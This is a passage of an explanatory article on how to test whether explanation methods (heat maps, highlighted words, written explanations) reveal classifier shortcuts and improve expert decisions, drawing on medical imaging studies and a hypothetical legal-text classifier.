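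Planted shortcuts are easier to find than most real ones because they decide the label every time, while a real shortcut such as "March" might only make a violation slightly more likely. The classifier with the planted token is also a new model, so the test shows how well a method works on a certain kind of model and text, not whether the displays in a particular rating study were faithful. Researchers can make the test more realistic by planting an ordinary word, such as "Thursday", as long as they first remove the texts in which it would predict the wrong label.

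A method can also make the opposite error and mark a shortcut that the model ignores. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with models that estimate bone age from X-rays of children's hands. They added a hospital's tag to the X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty and trained one model on these images. A second model had learned the task without relying on the tag. They gave both models X-rays with the tag and compared each heat map with an ideal map that marks only the tag. On their similarity score, identical images get 1 and two random images get far less than 0.1.

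| Method | Model uses the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The maps for the model that ignores the tag still resembled the ideal map quite closely. A radiologist who saw them would be right to call the tag irrelevant but wrong to conclude that the model relied on it.

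### Editing the text

Adebayo and colleagues knew which model used the tag because they had added it to new images and watched the predictions. They took X-rays that had no tag and that the model had not classified as "before puberty", and calculated:

$$\text{spurious score} = \frac{\text{images that switch to "before puberty" when the tag is added}}{\text{all these images}}$$

They counted a model as relying on the tag if the score was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1. The same test works for words. T.Y.S.S and colleagues flipped predictions by inserting "represented" into the facts.

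An edit can therefore confirm or refute an expert's suspicion. Suppose a lawyer sees "March" highlighted and suspects a shortcut. The researchers can proceed as follows:

1. Collect cases that contain "March" and that the lawyer hasn't rated, so that the cases that raised the suspicion don't also confirm it.
2. Replace "March" with "October" throughout each text, and have the lawyer check that the change makes no legal difference. In some cases it will, for example if a time limit expired in between.
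3. Run the classifier on both versions and record the change in probability and whether the predicted outcome changes.
4. As a control, replace another month, such as "June", with "October" in other cases.

Suppose that replacing "March" changes the predicted outcome in 30 of 200 cases, and replacing "June" changes it in 8 of 200. The difference is 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 17, so "March" matters more than "June". Both rates are far below the threshold of 0.85 for a planted tag, but a real shortcut can do harm without deciding every case. The researchers should also report the average change in probability, because an edit can lower the output from 0.95 to 0.70 without changing the predicted outcome.

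Unlike in the deletion-based metrics, a person chooses the word here, and the edited text still reads normally. The result doesn't depend on any attribution, so it can show whether the model or the highlights are at fault:

| "March" highlighted | Replacing it changes predictions | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses a shortcut, and the highlights reveal it. |
| Yes | No | The model is probably sound in this respect, and the highlights raised a false alarm. |
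| No | Yes | The model uses a shortcut, and the highlights hide it. |
| No | No | There is no sign of a problem with this word. |

Replacing a word can also have no effect because the text repeats the information. If the facts also give the date as "12.03.2004", the researchers have to change that too. Edits can only test features that someone thought of and can change. Adebayo and colleagues included a blurred image background among their shortcuts, and the heat maps didn't reliably reveal it. The length of a fact section is a comparable feature of text, because a lawyer couldn't point to any single word that represents it.

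### Having people predict the output

A person who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) therefore tests which explanations help users predict a model's behaviour. Nguyen's crowd workers did a version of this test, but they could see the highlights while guessing. If the highlighted words are "superb" and "moving", a worker can guess that the classifier called the review favourable without learning anything about how it will treat the next review.

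To measure learning, researchers can separate practice from testing. Two groups of lawyers study the same 20 cases with the classifier's predictions, but only one group sees highlights. All the lawyers then predict the classifier's output for 40 new cases without highlights. About half of the new cases should be ones the classifier gets wrong, since its correct outputs are easier to guess from the text alone. Researchers can make the test harder by asking how the output would change after an edit. A lawyer who has learned that the classifier relies on "March" will expect a lower probability when the month changes, while one who believes it relies on the beating will not.

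At the end, the lawyers rate how well they understand the classifier. Suppose those who saw highlights give an average rating of 4.1 out of 5 and predict 68% of the outputs correctly, while the others give 3.2 and predict 67% correctly. The highlights would then have made the lawyers more confident in their understanding but barely better at predicting the classifier's outputs.

The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 27 ophthalmologists worked with six types of model output. The doctors often believed that they understood the output better than they did.

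Researchers can also test whether people notice that a model is defective. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated whether they would recommend a classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some of them about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a shortcut.

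| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

The heat maps had some effect, since participants who saw them were more doubtful than those without explanations and gave a sound classifier a median of 4. But they still gave the defective classifier a median of 3, which is not a rejection. Only the warned participants who saw how much each named concept mattered gave it a 2, and this method works only if someone has already thought of the right concept. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which builds on this work, argues that some explanations may help to detect unknown shortcuts.

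### Measuring decisions

To find out whether highlights improve decisions, researchers have to compare decisions made with the prediction alone to decisions made with the prediction and highlights. A comparison with unaided decisions isn't enough, because the prediction may produce all the improvement. They also have to include cases where the model is wrong, since highlights can make a wrong prediction more convincing.

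Researchers rarely do all this. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The median study had 10 clinicians, and only eight studies had a low risk of bias. The table covers the studies that measured each outcome explicitly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 76% |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 73% |
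| Usefulness | 22 | 91% |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 68% |
| Safety when the model is wrong | 6 | 33% |

Much of the evidence on understanding, trust and usefulness comes from clinicians' own reports, which were generally favourable. Decisions also seem to improve in most studies, but some of these improvements have little to do with the explanations. In a study by Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours correctly in 82.5% of cases on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. Ud Din and colleagues count the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, but the heat maps added only 0.8 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The surgeons saw the heat maps last, so even this small gain may come partly from looking at the scan again.

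Of the changes that the heat maps prompted, 31% were wrong. If every change was between a right and a wrong grade, the share of decisions that changed, *c*, follows from the net gain:

$$(0.69 - 0.31)\,c = 0.8\% \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad c \approx 2.1\%$$

The heat maps would then have corrected about 1.4% of the decisions and turned about 0.7% from right to wrong. A rating study would not have shown how rarely the maps mattered, because the surgeons rated the maps' plausibility for every scan.

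Other studies in the review found no benefit or some harm. Carlile and colleagues (2020) gave 45 emergency physicians heat maps for chest X-rays during real COVID-19 care, and the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) found that 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately when they received more detailed explanations. Bergomi and colleagues (2025) tested ten clinicians on a set of cases that included deliberately misclassified ones, and the clinicians followed the model 86% of the time. Many researchers don't measure decisions. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies and found none that tested whether clinicians understood the explanations or the explanations influenced their decisions.

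### A large test with skin images

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares a heat map with other kinds of explanation in a much larger experiment. The paper is a preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The researchers had 623 lay people decide whether skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images with and without a model's help. The researchers chose the images so that the model was right about ten and wrong about two.

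Everyone saw the model's prediction and confidence. Depending on the group, they also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, an explanation written by GPT-4V (a language model that can process images), or nothing more. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the model's help. The table shows the change for each group in percentage points.

| Help | Model right | Model wrong | All images |
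|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | -14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | -15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | -17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | -21.1 | +7.7 |

Adding the heat map increased the benefit by 0.7 points over the prediction alone, nearly the same as among the neurosurgeons. The two groups' confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so the true difference could easily be zero.

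Every explanation made people follow the model more, whether the model was right or wrong. Written explanations had the best overall result only because the model was right about ten images out of twelve. If the gains and losses stayed the same, written explanations would do worse than the prediction alone with a model that was right less than about 58% of the time. A study that used only correct predictions would have shown their gain of 13.4 points but not their loss of 21.1.

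Xu and colleagues also had three dermatologists score the explanations from 1 to 5 for correctness and for how well they supported a diagnosis. Agreement was only fair to moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 and 0.37). The researchers counted an explanation as poor if either average score was below 3. When the model was right but the explanation was poor, lay people benefited about 12 points more from written explanations than from heat maps. Texts that dermatologists considered poor apparently persuaded lay people, so expert ratings of an explanation don't predict how lay readers will respond to it. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

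Another part of the experiment tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, in which they typed as many as three possible diagnoses. Without help, their first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases, and the model's help raised this by 21.5 points. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the largest improvement, 25.8%, with the prediction alone, compared with 17.7% with written explanations, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

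Xu and colleagues conclude that experienced physicians, unlike lay people, can resist wrong advice. The physicians' harder task may explain part of this difference, because they were right in 11.5% of cases and so had much less accuracy to lose than lay people, who were right in 69.7%. Both groups did worse when they saw a wrong prediction before making their own decision, so asking people to decide first may be a useful safeguard.

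Explanations can still improve decisions. Spitzer (2026) reports that physicians who interpreted radiology cases with a language model were 7.2% more accurate when it set out its reasoning step by step than when it gave no explanation. These were written explanations, so the result doesn't show that highlights would have the same effect.

### From expert ratings to suspect words

An edit test needs a suspect word, and experts who rate highlights can supply one if they also list the marked words they object to. Suppose lawyers have rated 40 displays, and the researchers then edit the listed words in new cases. Replacing an unsuspicious word changes the predicted outcome in 4% of cases. The numbers are invented:

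| Word | Displays in which lawyers listed it | Replacement | Predicted outcome changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| applicant | 14 | complainant | 3% |
| March | 9 | October | 15% |
| letter | 5 | message | 6% |

The lawyers objected to "applicant" most often, but the classifier hardly uses it, so retraining it to ignore the word would be a waste of time. The classifier does use "March" as a shortcut. The result for "letter" is too close to 4% to interpret without more cases.

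Listing words can reveal a shortcut even if the attribution method often misses it. Suppose the classifier relies on "March" in 20 of the 40 cases, the highlights mark it in 29% of those, and a lawyer lists it 90% of the time when it is marked. Her chance of listing it in any one of the 20 cases is 0.29 × 0.9, or about 0.26. If the displays are independent, the chance that she never lists it is about 0.74²⁰, or 0.2%. On average, she would list it in about five displays, which might barely change the average irrelevance rating but would be enough to start an edit test.

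The displays may not be independent, though, because a method can miss the same word every time. Researchers should also show the experts words that predict the outcome in the data, such as those T.Y.S.S and colleagues listed using decision trees. That list doesn't depend on an attribution method, so it can include shortcuts that the highlights never show.
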